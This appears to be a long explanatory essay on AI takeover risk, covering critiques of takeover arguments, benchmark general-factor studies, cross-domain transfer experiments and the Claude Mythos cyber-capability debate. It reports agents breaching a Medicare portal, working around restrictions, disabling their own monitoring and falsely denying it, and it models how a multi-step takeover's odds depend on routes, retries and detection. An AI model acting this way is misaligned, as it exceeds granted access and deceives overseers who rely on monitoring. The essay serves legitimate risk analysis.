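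The argument from the limits of individual genius is weaker when the genius can be copied. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help. But a company that can run one AI system with von Neumann's ability may be able to run thousands at once. Grace accepts that total ability matters, and that AI systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations probably could take over. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that other writers have already answered her objections or that a slightly different version of the risk argument avoids them. One such change is to ask what all the world's AI systems could do together, instead of what one slightly superhuman system could do alone.

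Alexander agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that monitoring and restricted access are valuable while AI is near the human level, but doubts that they would hold against something much more capable. He compares this to protecting an email account. A good password is usually enough against ordinary criminals, but an organisation that has to worry about a foreign intelligence service also checks whether its own staff are loyal, and the equivalent for AI is alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that intelligence services have budgets, staff and legal protection, which an AI system would first have to obtain. It is harder to say whether people would notice it doing so.

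Takeover also doesn't depend on any one plan, so a critic who shows that one route is blocked has to consider the others, including those nobody has thought of. People can also invent new defences, so those have to be considered too.

### Ten steps and two routes

Invented numbers show how much these considerations matter. Suppose a takeover requires ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all ten succeed is

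0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or about 35%.

Each step is very likely to work, yet the whole plan will probably fail. Now suppose there is a second route with the same chance of success, and that the two are independent. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.35)² ≈ 0.58, or about 58%.

The length of each route therefore supports the sceptic's case, but that case weakens if the system has many routes to try. Second attempts also make a large difference. If the system could try each of the ten steps twice, with independent results, its chance of completing a single route would rise to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

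The steps may not be independent. If they all depend on the same skill, a system that is good enough for the first is probably good enough for the rest. In the extreme case, the ten steps succeed or fail together, and the chance of completing the route is 90% instead of 35%. But early success may also alert people. If they notice after the fifth step and cut the chance of success at each remaining step to 50%, the chance of completing the route falls to 0.9⁵ × 0.5⁵, or less than 2%.

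The two routes may be linked as well. If a single safeguard either blocks both or blocks neither, the second route adds nothing and the chance stays at 35%. If the second works only when the first fails, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. A failed attempt on one route might also lead people to close the other. Multiplying guesses can't settle how likely a takeover is, because the answer depends heavily on how the steps are connected and how quickly people react.

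### The agent disclosures of autumn 2026

AI companies themselves have published some evidence about conduct and access. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of the agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

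Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. So agents sometimes exceed their instructions, and companies had given some of them enough access for this to affect outsiders. But an agent can be too persistent about an assigned task without seeking power, and none of these agents had to defeat people determined to stop it.

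*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades such events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The reported incidents seem to rank low on both. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, an external limit of the sort Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

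Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are more troubling for their view, because the agents interfered with the monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. Monitoring can also be slow when nobody interferes with it. In July a small Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the incident took two months to be detected and reported.

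## Do AI test scores point to one general ability?

Defenders of specialisation don't accept that an AI system's ability is broad, and test scores are an obvious place to look for evidence. Companies and researchers run the same AI models on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and the models that do well on one usually do well on the rest. Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people in 1904. Spearman attributed it to a single ability, "general intelligence", and psychologists have argued about that explanation ever since.

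### How to extract a general factor

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Suppose six models take tests in coding, biology and campaign planning.

| Model | Coding | Biology | Campaign planning | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 13.3 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 20 | 16.7 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 30 | 33.3 |
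| D | 40 | 30 | 40 | 36.7 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 60 | 53.3 |
| F | 60 | 60 | 50 | 56.7 |

The average score on each test is 35. Subtracting 35 from each of the 18 scores, squaring the results and adding them up gives 5,250, which measures how much the scores vary. The squared differences between each score and its model's own average (13.3 for model A) add up to only 400. One number per model therefore accounts for 4,850 of the 5,250, or 92% of the variation.

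The plain average works here because all three tests have the same average and the same spread. With real scores, researchers first rescale each test to make this true. They then calculate the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation, called the first principal component, and further components that account for what is left. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is

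(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The three invented tests correlate at 0.886, so the first component again accounts for 92% of the variance. With three unrelated tests, it would account for a third. A large first component is therefore another way of describing high correlations and doesn't explain them.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor (g) could arise without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, independent skills and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6, and a set of such tests will have a large first component. A later theory holds that separate abilities help one another grow, as reading helps a child learn history. Krakauer uses these theories to distinguish g as a summary of scores from g as a cause of them. Thomson's theory doesn't undermine the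 case for capability generalisation, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that the skills behind different tasks overlap substantially, and 36 shared skills out of 60 is a substantial overlap.

A strong general factor also doesn't mean that a model is equally good at everything. Dividing every campaign-planning score in the table by ten would lower the best one to 6 out of 100, but the correlations would not change, and the first component would still account for 92% of the variation after rescaling.

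### The factor in real scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses them so that the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

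comes as close as possible to the published results. The number a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests. Ho and colleagues write that one number "of course" can't capture everything a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity.

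Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to check how much a single measure of ability leaves out. The first component accounted for about half the variance in the scores, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The largest weights ranged from 0.19 to 0.30 and belonged to tests as different as graduate-level science questions, programming and competition mathematics. The second component was only slightly larger than expected from random data. It gave positive weights to agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to video understanding, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component, the "Claudiness" of the title, all came from Anthropic, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

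Epoch AI also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. If developers had improved mathematics and coding independently, the gap between 0.68 and 0.79 should have been much wider.

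Other researchers have found even stronger general factors. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though only 19 models had taken all five tests in the main analysis. One component accounted for 90% of the variance on those five. In earlier work, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance across 591 models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across 156. In people, the usual figure is 40% to 60%. These results don't show that AI models are more general than people, because the share depends on which tests and test-takers are included. Five tests of written questions and short programs will produce a higher figure than a set that includes video and computer use.

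Exam questions might correlate just because they are all exams. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this with 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or tasks with several steps. The data covered 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. A single component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores. The work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another, and they did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. The scores do contain more than one dimension, but the extra ones add little. When Zhu hid the scores on one work benchmark and predicted them from the other 11 tests, a simple average of those tests accounted for 77% of the variance, and a set of three factors accounted for 81%.

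Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, reached a similar result with 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model were enough to predict missing scores with a typical error of 4.6 percentage points. This could save a company a lot of testing, but only for models like those in the data, nearly all of which were trained on a wide range of subjects. If someone trained one of these models further on programming alone, we couldn't tell from the correlations whether its biology scores would rise, fall or stay the same.

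### Dates, size and shared data

The invented table can also show how a general factor can arise entirely from later models being better at everything. Suppose that models A and B came out in 2024, C and D in 2025, and E and F in 2026. In 2024 and 2025, the model that was better at coding was worse at biology, while in 2026 one model was better at both. Subtracting each year's average from the scores lowers the correlation between any two of the tests from 0.886 to −0.33.

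Real benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI gives the example of a measure that covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would put those two in the same order. A benchmark that covers only about a year of releases lacks such easy comparisons, so its correlations with other tests tend to be lower.

Release dates explain part of the general factor but probably not all of it. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment and the share of the variance common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall. The adjustment also removes real gains in capability between earlier and later models, so neither the raw figure nor the adjusted one measures exactly how much the abilities have in common.

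A model's size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects the number of parameters. In a large set of scores from open models, the dominant factor disappeared once Kearns modelled size separately. This is a good reason not to call the factor intelligence. The factor is still worth attention, because if making a model bigger improves its coding, biology and history together, developers can raise many abilities without working on each one, though they still need training data that covers all of them.

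Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and Krakauer gives this as another reason for scores to correlate. Suppose a company removes the junk from its copy of the web, which includes programming forums and biology papers. Its next model may improve at both subjects even if learning to program doesn't help it learn biology. Companies also know which benchmarks their customers look at and can train for all of them.

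Krakauer also believes that the general factor has weakened. On a set of four tests, the first component's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for those released in the next six months, and 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer thinks this happened because developers at first all trained ever larger models on more text, then began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before they answer.

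The last figure comes from only four models, which is too few to test. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the eight models in the 2023–24 group to see what chance alone would produce. In one shuffle out of twenty, the first component's share was 61% or more. With four models, chance could easily produce 64%. The earlier part of the decline has somewhat better support, since on five tests the share fell from 92% to 77% between two groups of seven models. Even so, replacing one or two models in either group could change the result a good deal.

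### One ability, or many that companies pay for

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the correlations. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes different work to improve. The scores still correlate because developers do all of that work for customers who want models that can do many things.

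Both explanations fit the same equation, which is the usual starting point for factor analysis:

score of model i on test j = wⱼ fᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here w is the weight of the test, f is the model's value on the general factor, and e is the remainder. In the deep world, f is the model's general ability. In the contingent world, f could be its developer's budget. If the makers of model F spent more than the makers of model C on coding, biology and campaign data, F would lead on all three tests. An analyst with only the scores couldn't tell which world had produced them.

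The variation in scores that a general factor doesn't explain might help show whether we are in the contingent world, where it should reflect what each company chose to work on. Epoch AI treats its second component as slight evidence for that world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Ho and colleagues likewise found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than the index predicted, and worse on one that required understanding images. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found a second dimension, which they say may reflect how much developers had prepared a model for each kind of task.

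This evidence is weak, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and it describes models from 2024 and 2025. By October 2026 an internal Claude model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the weakness in mathematics didn't last. Anthropic may have improved the mathematical training, or mathematics may have improved along with the model's other abilities.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These can show that a model is better at mathematics than its general score would suggest. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the method scales each index to match the general one, so the indices aren't evidence that different abilities improve at the same rate. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that wasn't in their training data and checking whether the results correlate with general capability, but outsiders don't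 know what the training data contained. A more direct method is to train a model in one field and measure the change in another.

The truth is probably a mixture of the two, and the proportions affect the risk of takeover. In a fully deep world, a model trained to write software and run laboratory equipment would also get better at deceiving its supervisors, whether or not anyone wanted this. In a fully contingent world, it would improve only at what people paid for. That would rule out some dangerous abilities, but companies and governments will pay for hacking and persuasion. Epoch AI expects capabilities to keep improving broadly even in the contingent world, as long as developers can afford the data and computing power.

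### Easy for people, hard for models

Most of these studies compare models only with other models. A single scale of ability is much harder to defend when people are included. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can fit both results.

In August 2026, researchers therefore extended Epoch's index to four scales, each with its own human baselines: fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-and-answer tests. The best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge, including committees of experts, and roughly level with skilled generalists at agentic tasks. On the puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. These placements are uncertain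 because only 6% of the possible scores were available. The calculation also settled on one set of scales only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human groups in noticeably different places.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for models' weak spots by writing 544 short questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers gave each question to 18 models several times and measured how often a model was right on a single try and how often it would be right on all of 16 tries, four at each variant.

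The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but got all 16 tries right for 86% of the groups on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind it on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. If capability means what a system can do reliably, the stricter measure is more relevant. People aren't perfectly reliable either. Individual volunteers, who weren't asked to answer 16 times, got 90.8% of the original questions right.

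People and models also made different mistakes. Across 19 types of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the types that people found harder tended to be easier for the models. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest types for people and among the hardest for models. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception.

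Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the exam can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The exam also isn't evidence against a general factor among models, because models can rank in much the same order in every area and still share a weakness that people don't have. When Kelly and colleagues sorted the questions into four broad areas, GPT-6.2 Astra came first or joint first in all of them.

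One result from the exam goes beyond correlation because it compares a model with itself. When Kelly and colleagues cut the amount of reasoning that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did before answering, its score on the stricter measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. Averaged over all 18 models, extra reasoning also helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures, so whatever it improves is not equally useful for every task.

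## Does training in one field improve performance in others?

Correlated benchmark scores can't show whether progress in one field caused progress in another. Researchers can test this by training a model in a single field and measuring how its performance changes in others. This change, called transfer, is positive if training in mathematics improves the model's programming and negative if it makes it worse.

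Most of these experiments start with a base model, which has learned to predict text from a large collection of documents and has had little other training. In reinforcement learning, the model then tries problems, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that earn a reward. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers, which often come from a stronger model.

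### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics had not transferred their gains to other fields. But the models differed in size, design and training data, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer, and another learned to imitate a larger model's solutions.

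Both copies became much better at mathematics. Their average over four tests rose from 27.7% to 53.8% with reinforcement learning and to 49.8% with fine-tuning. But in programming, reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 21.9%. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, reinforcement learning raised the average from 45.7% to 53.2% and fine-tuning lowered it to 21.1%.

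The largest gain was on a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, or about 55 points, after reinforcement learning on mathematics. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of only about 12 points for the same base model on the same test, from 54.3% before any mathematics training to 66.1% afterwards. The scores after training are nearly the same, so the difference is almost entirely in the base model's starting score. The most likely reason is that base models often fail to give an answer in the form a test expects, even when they could work it out, so the measured gain can depend heavily on how a study sets up its test.

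### The same problems, opposite results

Cheng and colleagues used 48,000 mathematics problems from the earlier study to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 by reinforcement learning. They then ran 18 tests, 14 of them outside mathematics. On eight of those 14, one model improved while the other got worse. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after | Gemma 3 before | Gemma 3 after |
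|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Questions about a conversation | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Both models also did worse on two tests of whether they refuse harmful requests, although Gemma's scores fell by less than two points, which could be due to chance.

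The comparison is imperfect because Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, while Qwen was a base model. Gemma also learned much less from the problems, gaining an average of about two points on the four mathematics tests, compared with 12 for Qwen. It therefore had less new skill to transfer. Yet it gained nine points at using tools and 26 on questions about a conversation. Its small improvement in mathematics can hardly have caused these much larger gains, so the training must have changed something else, perhaps how the model sets out its answers.

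The result that best supports the idea of general thinking skills came from a third run, in which Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics problems and trained for the same number of steps. As expected, the score on programming contests was higher than with mathematics alone, at 30.2% instead of 23.6%. But the score on a mathematics competition was also higher, at 46.2% instead of 33.1%, and planning reached 72.1%. Training of this kind is noisy, so some of the difference may be luck.

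Fine-tuning did far more damage. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics. Qwen learned more competition mathematics from fine-tuning than from reinforcement learning, but it got worse at programming and scored zero on one of the science tests. It had probably stopped answering in the form that test required. It can't have lost all its scientific knowledge, because it improved on the graduate-level science questions. The example solutions came from a larger Qwen model, and Cheng and colleagues think this is why training on them hurt Gemma more than Qwen.

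### How practice can help one task and harm another

Cheng and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing between choosing a strategy and carrying it out. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after its mathematics training, and used another AI model to sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and the trained model relied more heavily on fewer methods. About 13% of its answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers, but the original model might also have used that strategy if it had answered the question a few hundred times.

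In their mathematical model of this process, training on one set of problems changes which strategies a model prefers on another. Let π₀ be the original model's probability of choosing a strategy on a new task, S the set of strategies that training favours most for that task, and M the set that would work. After long training, the chance of choosing a strategy that works is

π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S).

Suppose the original model tries algebra 50% of the time, a systematic search 30% and small test cases 20%. Training favours algebra and search, so their probabilities rise to 62.5% and 37.5%, and the model stops trying small cases. If search is the only method that works on the new task, its success rate rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only small cases work, the rate falls from 20% to zero. This assumes the model carries out every strategy perfectly, which real models don't.

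On this account, the same training could help Qwen and harm Gemma because the two models started with different preferences. That is plausible, but Cheng and colleagues compared strategies only in Qwen.

The theory also predicts that training can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve, and experiments with Qwen gave some evidence of this. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, training raised Qwen's success rate on a single try from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 tries at each problem, it solved 25 problems, compared with 27 before training. On a planning puzzle that the original model hardly ever solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 tries.

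Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, examined which skills models keep after each kind of training. They divided reasoning into calculating, listing every possible case, following a process step by step, recalling facts and catching errors. To find the top speed of a weight on a spring, for instance, a model has to recall a formula for energy, follow the weight's motion, calculate the speed and check the units. They wrote or collected questions that each depend mainly on one skill. To test error-catching, they put a mistake in a correct solution.

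Fine-tuning on mathematics had uneven effects. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen became about three times as good at catching errors in mathematics but worse than the base model at listing cases and following a process. The 14-billion-parameter version got worse at calculating, following a process and, most of all, recalling facts. Reinforcement learning gave more even results, though neither method helped much with tasks that need little reasoning. Both methods changed about 98% of the model's parameters, and by similar amounts, so the difference must come from what the training rewarded. This study is not independent of the earlier experiment, since Huan is an author of both and both used the same larger models.

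### Some fields gain more than others

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each copy of a small Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one of four fields: mathematics, science, puzzles, and logic problems in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. They then tested every copy in all four fields.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
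|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The model's mathematics improved by 18 to 26 percentage points whichever field it practised. But its logic improved by 77 points when it practised logic problems and by at most 13 when it practised anything else. Solving puzzles also required training on puzzles.

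Yang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had read a great deal of mathematics before the experiment, so that almost any practice in reasoning brought this knowledge out. If so, training on logic taught the model little new mathematics but made it better at using what it already knew. On this account, logic and puzzles improved less because the model had seen fewer of them and had less knowledge to draw on. Consistent with this, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model scoring the answers, improved performance in mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did.

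The science column shows that a gain can be misleading. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would get 25% right. The model scored around 10% before mathematics training and 19.6% after it, both below chance. Much of the improvement probably came from the model giving any of the four listed answers more often.

The order of training also mattered. A model that learned mathematics and then science scored 40.8% in science, slightly better than the 38.3% it got from science alone. Reversing the order lowered the science score to 25.4%, about the same as guessing. Mixing fields avoided some of these losses. Training on science, mathematics and logic one after another gave a logic score of 63.8%, while training on all three together gave 95.4%.

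Studies disagree about which training fields most improve performance in others. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group working with even smaller models, found in *Transferability for General Reasoning* that mathematics was among the worst of six. Training on tables of data improved the simulation of programs and processes by 14.6 points, while the same amount of mathematics training improved it by 5.0. A month later, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ranked mathematics as the best of four fields. It measured the lowest accuracy that the researchers could mathematically guarantee. Mathematics training raised this guarantee in all three other fields, but training on database queries lowered it for mathematics by four points. The studies used different models, fields and measures, so there is little reason to expect one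 ranking to hold for every system.

### Learning how to study

The ability to learn is the skill whose transfer would matter most to whether AI could master any field. Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to train this ability in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a 35-billion-parameter model mathematics textbooks and problems to prove. As it worked, the model could look through the table of contents, search the book and read sections. It earned a reward for a correct proof and a bonus for using the book.

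Over all the test problems, the model's success rate with a book rose from 51.5% to 79.5%. The gain was just as large on probability and statistics, from 56.8% to 86.7%, although this training included neither subject. Some of the improvement came from better reasoning, since the model's overall success rate without a book also rose, from 55.7% to 71.7%. But the book had made its results slightly worse before training and made them better afterwards, so the model had also learned to use a book it had never seen, on a subject it had not practised in this way.

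The skill seemed completely general within mathematics, but it helped little on closely related tasks outside it. The trained model gained 1.7 points on a test of finding answers in a large collection of web documents and 2.3 points on a test of learning from supplied material. A model that learned to study programming manuals might therefore pick up an unfamiliar programming language quickly and still be slow to learn from the results of a vaccine trial.

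### From small models to the frontier

These experiments show that training in one field can improve or worsen performance in others, and that the effect depends on the model as well as the fields. They are a poor guide to how much transfer to expect in the leading systems, because the models had between 1.7 billion and 35 billion parameters and some of the training was very brief. A training run in *Where and What to Reward?* took the equivalent of 20 to 27 hours on a single chip.

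Starting from a base model also tends to exaggerate positive transfer, because a little practice in answering questions can raise scores on many tests at once, and leading models have already had that practice. Training on one field at a time, however, exaggerates the harm to other fields, because companies mix fields and can add data wherever a score drops. Larger models may also share more skills between fields, but nobody can tell from experiments with small models.

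A deeper limitation is that all the models had been trained on text about nearly every subject before the experiments began, so the results don't show whether training on billions of lines of program code makes a model better at biology. Answering that would require training large models from scratch with and without the code, which would be very expensive.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

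In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too dangerous to release widely because of its skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to give defenders early access, calls these abilities "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills" ("agentic" means able to work through a long task without supervision). A second Anthropic page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, argues that a model able to understand and change complex software can also find its vulnerabilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train the model on any security tasks.

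If this is right, a dangerous ability appeared as a by-product of training for something else, much as one would expect from Soares's argument. But Beren Millidge, who disagrees with Soares about whether alignment generalises, suspects that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks. He points out that they suit reinforcement learning very well, because checking whether an attack has worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic already had suitable practice environments from its safety tests. The model also seemed to improve most at security, a good deal at programming and less elsewhere, as Millidge would expect from targeted training. He calls his hypothesis speculative and has no inside information.

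Security wasn't the only field in which the model improved sharply. *Overview*, a digest of the report that Anthropic published with the model, gives its score on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad as 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. On a standard programming test, the score rose from 80.8% to 93.9%. However, Anthropic may have trained the model intensively on mathematics too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, objected that the model was no better at biology than its predecessor and was "tuned to particular things". Zvi concedes that it didn't improve on every test but still considers it substantially closer to general intelligence.

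Outside testers have confirmed that the skill is real. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level security challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a month later a newer version finished the simulation in six of ten attempts, and also finished a second one that no earlier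 model had completed.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit known weaknesses. Mythos's advantage at finding new ones was harder to establish. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May, but they were also spending far more on the search. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

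This evidence can't show whether Anthropic or Millidge is right, because both explanations predict a model that is very good at attacking software. Both could also be partly true. Millidge thinks general programming skill gave the model a good enough start for practice on attacks to work. To distinguish the two explanations, Anthropic would have to say what was in the training data, or retrain the same model without any security tasks and compare the results.

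Even on Anthropic's account, the skill transferred only to a closely related task. Looking for a security flaw is much like looking for any other fault in a program, and the model could use the same knowledge of code for both. If Marcus is right about biology, the case is evidence that skills transfer between neighbouring fields but not between distant ones. Even so, a company that sets out only to make a model better at programming may also make it better at hacking.

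### The research results of autumn 2026

The same question about transfer applies to OpenAI's solutions to open problems in mathematics, and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in complexity theory. It also applies to four cryptography papers that Anthropic published in November, based on results from an internal Claude model. One paper described a new attack on a kind of encryption, and the other three supported the security of related systems.

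These results are strong evidence that a model can go from some skill at a task to skill beyond the human level. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models could not have been trained on the solutions and must have gone beyond the examples they learned from. Whether the results also support transfer from one field to others depends on what else was in the training data, which neither company has disclosed. Refuting a conjecture in complexity theory would be a striking case of transfer if the model had practised only algebra, but much weaker evidence if it had practised on thousands of problems in complexity theory.

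The three fields are also closely related. Complexity theory and much of cryptography are effectively branches of mathematics, and researchers in all three make progress by proving results that other people, or a computer, can check line by line. Success in all three shows that the models can construct proofs on a broad range of topics, but it is little evidence of how they would perform in fields where the data come from patients or voters.

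A company could learn more by leaving one branch of mathematics out of a model's reinforcement learning, as Kong and colleagues did with probability and statistics, and then testing the model on open problems from that branch. The model's earlier training would still have included text about the subject. But if the model solved those problems nearly as often as one trained on such problems with reinforcement learning, a large part of the skill must have come from other training.

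## What human evolution shows about AI, and what it does not

Training experiments on small models can't show how far skill might spread in a much more capable system. Humans are the only known case in which skill has spread very far. People draw two arguments from that case, one about the range of tasks AI could master and one about whether AI would take control.

### From the savannah to the moon

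The argument about range runs as follows:

1. Natural selection shaped human brains for life in small groups of hunter-gatherers.
2. People with nearly the same brains later worked out the laws of motion, built rockets and, in 1969, landed on the moon.
3. So a process that selects for one set of tasks can produce a system that goes on to master very different ones.
4. AI training also selects for success at a limited set of tasks.
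5. So an AI system may go on to master tasks very different from those in its training.

Soares supports his wider argument about general thinking skills by pointing out that humans reached the moon without first going through generations of selection against bad rocket engineers.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The step from the fourth to the fifth works only if AI training resembles natural selection in whatever way made the human case possible. The word "system" in the third premise also needs care. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, using mathematics and engineering that others had built up over centuries, so the moon landing is much better evidence of what a society of brains can do than of what one can do alone.

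### The second species argument

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out the argument about control, which in slightly expanded form is:

1. When humans and other animals want the same land, humans usually get it.
2. They get it mainly because they have superior cognitive abilities.
3. So if something with better cognitive abilities than humans appears, humans will lose control of the future to it.
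4. AI will have better cognitive abilities than humans.
5. So humans will lose control of the future to AI.

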